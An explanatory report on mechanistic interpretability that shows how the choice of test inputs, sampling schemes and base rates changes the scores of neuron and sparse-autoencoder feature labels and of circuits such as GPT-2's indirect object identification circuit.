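# How the Choice of Test Inputs Changes the Score of a Neural Network Explanation

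## What an explanation score measures and where the inputs enter

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe the inner workings of a trained neural network in terms that a person can follow. Much of their output consists of either short descriptions of what makes a small part of a network active or lists of the parts that together carry out a task, such as working out who receives a gift in a sentence. Either kind of explanation may be wrong, so researchers grade it with an explanation score, a number for how well it predicts or reproduces the network's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. Choosing different inputs can turn a high score into a low one, even when the explanation and the network stay the same.

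### Units, labels and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position. Researchers usually call a neuron active on a token when its activation is above zero or some other threshold. Many neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

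For this reason many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, that is, a weighted combination of many neurons, and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations x of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

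Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so most fᵢ(x) are zero for any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. This report uses "unit" when a statement applies to both neurons and features. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the word for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input.

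A label is a short natural-language description of what makes a unit active. One feature in the Anthropic model is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge. Language models now write most labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A researcher collects texts on which the unit is active, asks a language model what they have in common, and then checks whether another model can use the answer to predict the unit's activations on new text. This check yields a simulation score if the second model predicts activation values, which the researcher correlates with the real ones, and a detection score if it only sorts activating texts from non-activating ones.

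A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model tends to add "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. To test a circuit, a researcher ablates the rest of the network, which means replacing each component's activation with a fixed value, an average or a value from another input to remove its contribution. Faithfulness is the share of the full network's task behaviour that remains.

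### A score needs its inputs

Write S(E; D) for the score of explanation E over inputs drawn from D. The letter D stands for the evaluation distribution, meaning a population of inputs together with their frequencies; what a researcher actually scores is a sample from it. The notation has precedents. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines Score(E, D) for a label as

Score(E, D) = Corr( â(x | E), a(x) ), taken over all x in D,

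where a(x) is the unit's real activation on input x and â(x | E) is the activation that a language model predicts from the label. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise treat every evaluation of a label as a function of three things, the unit, the label text and a dataset.

The score S(E; D) depends on the test inputs D, so the same explanation can have different, equally correct scores on different inputs, and a score quoted without D is incomplete. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label reads "year 2000 and 2001". The label is scored on ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random from a large corpus. The first five all contain "2000", as the label predicts, so only a random text containing "2001" can reveal the error.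 If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about half a percent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. If the label is instead tested on sentences written to fit it, about half would contain "2001", and the neuron would be inactive on those.

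### Precision, recall and base rate

A table of four counts can show most of the ways a label can be wrong. Huang and colleagues examined a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "days of the week". The neuron was active in a sentence about a Wednesday music class, inactive on "Thursday" in another sentence, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The table below uses invented counts for a similar neuron and 10,000 texts.

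| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text fits the label | 60 | 40 |
| Text does not fit the label | 20 | 9,880 |

A label's precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. Its recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the label, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. The base rate is the share of all inputs that activate the unit, here 80 of 10,000, or 0.8%.

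A label that is too broad loses precision and one that is too narrow loses recall, which Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate with six animal pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that is active on pets is active on the first three. The label "animal" has recall 1 and precision 0.5, while "dog" has precision 1 and recall 0.67. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" scores 1 on both. The same thing happens whenever raters see only a unit's most activating inputs and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a test measures only recall, so a sufficiently vague label will pass it.

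Base rates are often tiny. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a corpus where that script makes up 0.13% of tokens. Arabic tokens make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, so its base rate is at most about 0.16%, and a random sample of a thousand tokens will contain fewer than two active ones on average. Researchers therefore add activating inputs to the sample, which changes D.

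Tian and colleagues define feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples. In their illustration, the feature responds to watermelons. A language model writes new sentences that mention watermelon, and the sensitivity is the fraction of them on which the feature is active. In medicine and statistics, sensitivity is another name for recall, and this fraction is the feature's recall when the feature is treated as a detector of the concept. Scoring a label instead treats the label as a prediction about the feature, so the same fraction corresponds to the label's precision.

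### Where a choice of inputs enters

Inputs enter a score at five points, and a published result may be explicit about some of them and silent about the rest.

1. The examples from which the explanation was made. When researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, they ran the smaller model on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 with the highest activations, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, recount in their course notes. Circuits have such examples as well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the common recipe: estimate how much each connection matters on each example, average over the dataset, and keep the top-ranked connections. Scoring on those same examples rewards overfitting, so Oikarinen and colleagues ask for test data that share nothing with them.

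2. The activating test inputs. These may come from the top of a unit's range or from all of it. For the Arabic feature, the share of active tokens that really are Arabic script is 98% at high activations and 25% where the feature is barely active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, too, has weaker activations on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A sample from the top flatters both labels.

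3. The non-activating test inputs. A random text seldom comes anywhere near a label's subject, and a unit's silence on it is easy to predict. Low precision shows up only on texts that fit the label and leave the unit silent, like the sentences with "2001".

4. The prompts that define a circuit's task. Rai and colleagues note that a task in circuit research has no formal specification apart from a dataset. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, break it down into a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. For IOI the distribution is 15 sentence templates with the names in one of two orders. That is a small slice of the ways in which English speakers report who gave what to whom.

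5. The inputs that supply replacement activations in ablation. Setting a component to zero requires none, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value with no claim to be neutral for the network. Mean ablation averages activations over a bank of prompts. Resample ablation borrows them from a single other prompt, the donor in the vocabulary of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026).

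The replacement inputs help determine what the circuit has to do, but they are the easiest to overlook because they are not among the circuit's own test prompts. Mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen replacement prompts and keep whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The standard replacements for IOI use the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Activations from such prompts still carry the form of the sentence but not the fact that one particular name occurred twice, so the circuit has to supply only what is missing. With other replacement prompts, it would have to supply something else. The score also depends on how a researcher uses the replacements. Zhang and colleagues scored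 the 26-head IOI circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation and at 0.644 with resample ablation. The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is found for the same model and task, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

### Three reasons for a changed score

If S(E; D) is high but S(E; D′), on other inputs, is low, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

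The explanation may be wrong outside the first set of inputs. In that case, the inputs it was based on happened to share a property other than the one the unit responds to, and in the new inputs the two properties do not always occur together. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs", but which did not activate on texts written to fit that label. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, which is a third-person singular verb. A label naming that trigger would have fit both sets of texts, so the remedy in such a case is a better explanation.

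The unit or the network may instead behave differently on the new inputs. The Arabic feature does not activate on several occurrences of the Arabic definite article, the prefix "al-", exactly where another feature for Arabic script is active. "Arabic script" is still a fair explanation of the first feature, but its precision would drop on a corpus where that prefix is common. The same problem arises on a larger scale with circuits. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of prompts while keeping the task the same, and found that a circuit from one version often failed on another. They take this as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different versions. If so, a circuit can be correct for the prompts it came from but not apply to others, and it needs either a narrower claim or a second circuit to cover the other prompts.

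These two cases are hard to tell apart for labels. A label with enough exceptions could account for any gap in a unit's behaviour, so the distinction depends partly on how long a description one will accept. Tian and colleagues stress a further complication with features. Unlike a neuron, which is part of the network, a feature is the SAE's approximation to something in the network, so when it fails to respond to a text that fits its label, either the label or the feature may be wrong. Their test leaves out the label and generates new texts directly from the activating examples.

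The two scores can also differ by chance because the estimates are noisy. This is likely when the concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a small random sample may contain no instance of the concept. The people who judge the inputs also make mistakes. In that study, paid raters erred about 13% of the time on concepts chosen for being clear. At that rate, if errors are random, a rater who checks 1,000 pictures, 10 of which show the concept, will mark about 9 of those 10 and about 129 of the others. Small samples are a problem for circuit scores too. Zhang and colleagues, who studied whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, dropped an addition task because the model made only seven mistakes on its test set.

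Noise is the easiest of the three to check for, so it makes sense to check it first. Rai and colleagues resample their test prompts many times with replacement (bootstrapping) to measure how much a circuit's score varies by chance. They count a circuit as failing on a new version of the task only if it scores lower than a circuit found on that version by more than this chance variation.

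## Sampling test inputs for a neuron or feature label

Researchers usually score a label on a few hundred texts at most, out of a corpus that may hold millions. They can easily run the network over the whole corpus, so they know where the unit is active before they choose test inputs. Finding out which texts fit the label takes more work, because a person or a large language model has to read each one. The sampling scheme determines which texts are judged, and two schemes applied to the same label can estimate quite different quantities.

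### Explain, simulate, correlate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual procedure, which OpenAI used to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was the explainer model, which wrote each neuron's label from its top-activating texts. GPT-4 was also the simulator, which used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

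Correlation stands in for a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the project's gold standard. The researcher puts the simulated activations into the running network in place of the real ones and measures how much the network's next-token predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The change is measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they preserve the predictions no better than a constant would. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

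Both scores need test texts. Most neurons activate rarely, so a neuron may not activate at all in a small random sample, which leaves the correlation undefined because the activations are constant. Polysemantic neurons caused a second problem, since no short label can cover several unrelated triggers. The project therefore also reported a top-and-random score, which uses both a neuron's top-activating texts and randomly chosen ones. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this was a way to check the method as if someone had already solved polysemanticity.

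Most of the labels still scored poorly. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is narrower than its overall behavior. The company also warned that high-scoring labels could perform very poorly on texts unlike those tested. Huang and colleagues later found that even the best-scoring labels were far from faithful.

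### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which limits how many texts a researcher can test. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with simpler questions. They reasoned that SAE features are inactive so often that most of the variation in a feature lies in whether it is active rather than how strongly. A good label should therefore work as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating texts.

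In detection, a judge model sorts five texts at a time by whether they fit the label. In fuzzing, each text has certain tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens the label predicts. Suppose a label says that a feature responds to the tight end position in American football. For detection, the judge only has to recognise that a sentence about a New England Patriots tight end fits the label. For fuzzing, it also has to check the marked words, accepting the sentence if "tight end" is marked and rejecting a football sentence if "about" is marked. A label that names the right token but omits the context the feature depends on can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

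With 100 texts per feature and the open model Llama 3.1 70B as judge, scoring 100,000 features costs an estimated $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. The estimate for simulation is about $3,600 if the researcher can read the probabilities that the judge assigns to tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not offer. Without those probabilities, simulation has to proceed token by token, and the estimate rises to about $18,700. The cheaper scores also agree with human ratings, with a rank correlation across 81 labels of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

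The choice of texts still matters when the judge is asked a different question. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, describes a fuzzing score that samples activating texts from different quantiles of a feature's range. In the non-activating texts, it marks random tokens in the same proportion as in the activating ones. A random word in an unrelated text is usually easy for a judge to reject, so the non-activating examples have the same weakness as random texts in a detection score.

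### Four ways to draw the sample

The cheapest scheme uses top-activating inputs only. Oikarinen and colleagues show what it measures by putting different scoring methods into one notation. For a given dataset, let a be the list of the unit's activations and c the list of numbers saying how well the label fits each input, such as the share of raters who think it does. A score is then some function s(a, c), and 19 existing methods can be written this way. Rating the top inputs amounts to computing

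s = Σᵢ Aᵢ Cᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is 1 if input i is among the most activating and 0 otherwise, and Cᵢ is 1 if at least half of the raters say the label fits. Inputs with Aᵢ = 0 drop out of both sums. What remains is the label's recall on the top of the unit's range, hence the perfect score for "animal" in the previous section.

This score also leaves out the unit's lower activations, which can produce nearly all of its effect on the network's behaviour. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the 100 top-activating inputs account for only about 1.5% of a neuron's impact, so a label could describe those images perfectly without describing any of the inputs responsible for the rest.

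Random sampling, by contrast, draws inputs at the frequencies they have in the corpus, so it estimates the score on the corpus itself and needs no correction. However, it takes many inputs because many features rarely activate. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and a large SAE trained on it, about 15% of the features in an average layer never activated and about 30% activated no more than 200 times. For a feature active in one text out of 1,000, a researcher needs about 100,000 random texts to get 100 activating ones. At the detection prices above, scoring them would cost nearly $6 per feature instead of about half a cent, or about $588,000 for 100,000 features. With a sample small enough to afford, the researcher learns almost nothing about how well the label fits activating texts and spends most of the budget on texts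 unrelated to the label.

The top-and-random scheme solves the shortage of activating inputs and has become standard for simulation scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues list Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 feature studies among those that used it. The resulting score is a correlation over a mix of texts that doesn't occur in any corpus. The mix includes few texts with moderate activations, because these are too weak for the top group and too rare to turn up in the random one. The random texts give only a little information about precision.

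That weakness favours broad labels. EleutherAI, Paulo and colleagues' research group, illustrates this with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A top-and-random sample will readily expose the narrow label, because some of the top texts contain "won't stop". It will expose the broad label only if the random texts include "stop" in some other phrase. The OpenAI paper, which introduced the method, credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

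A fourth option is to stratify, taking a fixed number of activating texts from each level of activation. Paulo and colleagues took ten from each decile of a feature's activations, 100 in all, and added 100 non-activating texts. Because each decile contains the same number of activating texts, the share of the 100 activating texts that fits the label is a fair estimate of recall over the feature's whole range. Estimates for a single decile are less precise because they use only ten texts. If a label fits 90% of a decile, the estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The decile curves in the study are informative because they average over more than 500 features.

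For those curves, the researchers labeled the same features in different ways, sometimes showing the explainer model only top-activating texts and sometimes texts from the whole range. Labels made from top texts were concise, specific and better at ruling out non-activating texts. However, they missed much of what else activated the feature, and their accuracy fell faster in the lower deciles. Labels made from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Researchers who write and test labels using only top-activating texts will therefore see that the labels are specific but not how much they leave out.

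A label's score can also drop in the lower deciles because weak activations are sometimes noise. The Arabic feature from the previous section was active on mostly non-Arabic tokens at the bottom of its range, so a label that fails there may still describe the feature well. Some features cannot be described in terms of their inputs at all. One Gemma feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple property. Its label had a detection score of 0.6, little better than guessing. Drawing the texts differently would not help, and Paulo and colleagues propose describing such features by their effect on the output instead.

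### The same label at different base rates

All of these schemes except purely random sampling raise the share of activating inputs in the test far above its natural level, and this changes some scores much more than others. Suppose a label fits 90% of the texts that activate a unit and 2% of those that do not. If a researcher tests it on 100 texts of each kind, the label fits 90 activating texts and two non-activating ones, so its precision is 90/92, or about 0.98.

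Now take a million texts at the natural base rate, with the unit active on one in 1,000. There are 1,000 activating texts, of which the label fits 900, and 999,000 non-activating ones, of which it fits 19,980. Precision is 900/20,880, or 0.04. In general, with recall r, a share f of non-activating inputs that fit the label, and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The correlation between "the label fits" and "the unit is active", each coded as 0 or 1, also depends on b:

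correlation = (r − f) √( b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q)) ), where q = rb + f(1 − b) is the share of all inputs that fit the label.

| Base rate | Precision | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last row is not an extreme case, since Paulo and colleagues put the activating share for a typical SAE feature below 0.01% of contexts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating inputs, here 90% and 98%. A detection test with equal numbers of both kinds of input estimates this average. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing features that activate at different rates, but a researcher cannot infer from it how often the unit will be active on a text that fits the label.

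How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Recall, which is 0.9 in every row, matters to someone who sees that the unit is active and wants to know whether the text fits the label. Precision matters if they rely on the unit to activate on every text that fits the label. At a base rate of 0.1%, the unit would be inactive on 96% of those texts.

A small test may miss the problem. The chance that none of 20 random non-activating texts fits the label is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, so about two tests in three would show no error. A hundred texts are better but still too few. If none of them fits the label, the true share of non-activating texts that fit it could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With a base rate of 0.1% and recall of 0.9, that would mean a precision of about 0.03.

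In the OpenAI project, Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space that would be easier to explain. They started with a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and adjusted the direction to raise the correlation with the simulation. In layer 10, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. Atkinson and Feucht report both figures and identify 0.718 as a top-and-random score, but do not state which sampling produced 0.147. They also rank 0.718 above roughly 98.5% of the neurons found by the original method, so both scores may well use the same sampling. But if 0.147 came from random texts alone, some of the gap would be due to the sampling. In the example above, changing only the proportions raises a single label's correlation from 0.19 to 0.88. The fivefold difference is therefore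 not a reliable measure of the gain from optimising directions unless both scores used the same scheme.

### Two sanity checks for a metric

Because so many metrics are in use, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. A reliable metric should score the correct label higher than labels that are too narrow or too broad. Their Missing Labels Test takes the list c for a correct label and sets a random half of its entries to zero, as if the label fit only half of the inputs it should. The Extra Labels Test simulates the opposite error by making the label fit inputs outside the concept. A metric fails either test if its score hardly changes. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary for a reliable metric, but not sufficient.

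They ran the checks on 18 metrics, using neurons from hidden and final layers as well as linear probes, in vision and language models. Only five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two

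For the pets neuron from the previous section, IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the correct label scores highest.

Recall fails the Extra Labels Test because it cannot fall when a label fits more inputs. Precision has the opposite weakness, because removing a random half of the inputs that fit the label removes correct and incorrect ones in equal proportion and leaves the ratio about the same. The mean activation difference, which compares average activation on inputs that fit the label with the average on all others, has a similar flaw. Removing a random half of the fitting inputs leaves their average about the same, and if the concept is rare, adding the removed inputs to the large remaining group barely changes that group's average.

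The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure for classifiers, also fails. If a perfect label for a unit with a base rate of 0.1% is broadened to fit twice as many inputs, half of the inputs it fits don't activate the unit. Over the whole dataset, precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. AUC, which equals balanced accuracy for yes-or-no labels like these, falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the extra inputs are a tiny share of all the non-activating ones.

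Top-and-random sampling usually fails to penalise the same broadened label. Twenty random texts have only about a 2% chance of including one of the extra inputs, so in about 98 tests out of 100 the broadened label gets the same score as the perfect one. Pearson correlation passes both checks on a full dataset, but Oikarinen and colleagues count it as a failure on a top-and-random sample. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "correlation" alone whether a paper's score penalises labels that are too broad.

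### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling activating inputs still has the advantage of making scores less variable. If only 0.1% of texts activate a feature, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so scores from random samples vary widely. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling the top activations introduces bias, but describe it as a way to reduce variance without the heavy computation of running simulation on hundreds of texts per feature. Oversampling is reasonable for screening out labels that do not fit even the strongest activations. It is less suited to choosing between two labels that both fit them, since it will seldom penalize the broader label for being too broad.

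Statisticians have a standard remedy called importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a convenient distribution q instead of the natural distribution p, and then multiplies each result by p(x)/q(x). For any quantity h,

average of h under p = average of h · p/q under q,

provided that q gives some chance to every input that matters. The correction costs almost nothing for labels, because the researcher can count how often the unit is active without asking any judge.

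In the balanced test above, half the sample is activating, against 0.1% of the corpus, so each activating text gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each non-activating text gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The reweighted precision is

(90 × 0.002) / (90 × 0.002 + 2 × 1.998) = 0.04

which is the value for the natural base rate, from the same 200 judgments that gave 0.98 without weights.

The estimate is still unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the two non-activating texts that happened to fit the label. If the sample had included only one such text, the reweighted precision would be 0.08, and if it had included none, as happens in about 13% of samples, the precision would be 1. Reweighting corrects the proportions but can't reveal errors that the sample missed. To find those, the researcher has to pick non-activating texts that are more likely to fit the label.

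Suppose a crude filter flags 4% of the non-activating texts, including all of the 2% that fit the label. If the researcher takes 80 non-activating test inputs from the flagged texts and 20 from the rest, about 40 will fit the label. The standard error on the estimate of f is then about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random sample of 100 non-activating texts. A random sample would need nearly 4,000 non-activating texts to be as accurate.

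Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, apply this idea to human ratings of labels for neurons in image classifiers. Their target is the correlation over a full set of 50,000 images. Labeling all of them for a single neuron and explanation would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could reach $1 million. In theory, the best distribution to sample from is

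q*(x) ∝ | ā(x) · c̄(x) |

where ā is the activation and c̄ the fit of the label, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. This picks each image in proportion to its contribution to the correlation. The difficulty is that c̄ is exactly what the raters are supposed to find out. The researchers therefore estimate it with SigLIP, an inexpensive model that scores how well an image matches a text, and draw from a mixture:

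q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, including those on which SigLIP is wrong. It also keeps any single image from dominating the result, since p/q cannot exceed 5. A poor guide makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it towards the guide's predictions.

Guided sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. A second technique, which accounts for raters' mistakes, cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Raters hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time, compared with the 13% that Oikarinen and colleagues had measured in an earlier version of the study with fewer neurons and images. At a 23% error rate, a majority vote is unreliable for rare concepts. If 5% of images contain the concept and two out of three raters say an image contains it, the probability that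 it does is only 15%. If all three say so, the probability is 66%. The 2026 study uses these probabilities in place of the votes, and one version of the technique starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of 5% for every image.

Together the two techniques reduced the cost of the comparison by a factor of about 40, from an estimated $90,000 with uniform sampling and majority votes to $2,160. That covered 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. Using SigLIP instead of human raters gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study, so a group without that budget can still estimate the full correlation.

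The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes its lead to fitting the whole range of activations, which no other tested method did. Two recent methods that use language models to write the labels, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did not beat simpler ones. The proposed reasons are that they concentrate on highly activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and that their descriptions vary more in quality.

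A similar approach should work for text, although the figures above come from image classifiers, and SAE features are often rarer than the concepts in those datasets. The embedding method of Paulo and colleagues, in which a small model turns the label and each text into vectors and compares them, could guide the sampling. Scoring 100 texts per feature this way costs about $50 per 100,000 features. The method's rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, which is too low for a final score but possibly enough to find the non-activating texts that a better judge should score.

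## Testing a label on inputs built to expose its errors

A label implies that the unit is active on every text that fits it and on no other text. Only a fitting text can reveal an exception to the first half of that claim, and only an activating text can reveal an exception to the second. Random samples contain few of either, so a researcher who wants to find a label's errors has to write such texts or search for them:

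1. Write texts that fit the label and count how many leave the unit inactive. These errors lower the label's precision.
2. Collect texts from a corpus that activate the unit and count how many do not fit the label. These errors lower its recall.
3. Add near misses, such as a fitting sentence with one word changed so that it no longer fits, or a text that resembles the unit's activating texts but leaves it inactive. Near misses reveal labels that are slightly too narrow or too broad.

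### An audit of 300 well-scored labels

Huang and colleagues used the first two steps to audit OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8 on the usual mix of top-activating and random texts, somewhat more than OpenAI had reported. They then chose 300 of these neurons at random.

They treated each label E as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, but also for phrases like "the year before 2002". Such a set has no end, so they approximated it with a finite list. The claim they tested was that, for every test string q,

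a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧,

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on q, or its highest activation if q has several tokens.

For the first test set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each string fit the label. For labels about spelling, they used a program instead of GPT-3.5, because a language model has no direct access to the letters in a token. They checked the test sets by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

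Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. So the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the sentences written to fit their labels, and half of the sentences that activated them did not fit the labels. The labels still carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00. But among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

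Some of the errors suggest a better label. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and its precision errors involved days that did not follow "on". A label that mentioned "on" would have fit both sets of texts better. For another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were similar for both. In a manual check of 100 labels with recall errors, at least six had errors involving antonyms. Most of the other errors involved texts with no clear relation to the label. These texts often had a theme of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

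The audit also tested whether neurons with a given label play the role in the network that the label suggests. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes the sentence "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from the same sentence about another country. If those neurons carry the location, the network should name the other country's capital. Choosing neurons by their labels and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks. It worked better than random on number tasks, but still far worse than choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the network's answer.

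### How a half-wrong label keeps its score

A label can have a high simulation score but poor precision, as in the earlier example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts will almost never include it.

Even when "2001" does turn up, the label is likely to stay above 0.8. Suppose that each year appears once in its text and that the neuron's activation on "2000" is always the same. If k of the five random texts contain "2001", the correlation over all tokens is approximately

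√( 5 / (5 + k) ),

because the label is right about every token except those k. This gives 0.91 for one such text, 0.85 for two and 0.79 for three. The label would therefore fall below 0.8 only if at least three of the five random texts contained "2001", which has a probability of about one in 100 million.

Sentences written to fit the label quickly expose the error. If half of them contain "2001", precision is 0.5, and five sentences have a 97% chance of including at least one with that year. A researcher drawing texts at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding the year at least once.

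However, the precision of 0.5 depends on how often each year appears in the test set. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in the corpus, the label's precision on the corpus would be 0.9. The audit's average of 0.64 has the same limitation, because it weights all 20 listed phrases equally, however rare they are in ordinary text.

### Objections to the audit

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, although very weak activations may be noise. A higher threshold would probably raise recall if many of the activations on unrelated texts are weak. It could not raise precision, because it could only reclassify fitting sentences from active to inactive. The choice of zero therefore favours the labels on precision.

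OpenAI's claim was also narrower than the one the audit tested, because it covered only top-activating behaviour. Such a claim can be true even if the neuron is weakly active on many other things or inactive on some texts that fit the label. Huang and colleagues see no inconsistency between the high scores and their own results. The audit is evidence against a stronger interpretation of the labels, in which "days of the week" means that the neuron is active on days of the week and on nothing else.

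By the formula in the paper, recall is the share of activating sentences in the combined test set that fit the label, so it depends on how many sentences of each kind the set contains. If 13 of 20 sentences that fit the label activate a neuron and the researchers add 13 activating sentences that do not fit, recall is 0.50. If they add 26, it drops to 0.33. The 0.50 therefore does not estimate how often the label fits when the neuron is active in ordinary text. Estimating that would require a random sample of the neuron's activating texts.

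The correlation of −0.1 is also easy to overread, since it covers only scores between 0.8 and 1. Restricting a variable to a narrow range weakens its correlation with anything else. If the correlation over all neurons is ρ, and the scores in the restricted group vary u times as much as scores overall, the expected correlation within the group is

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

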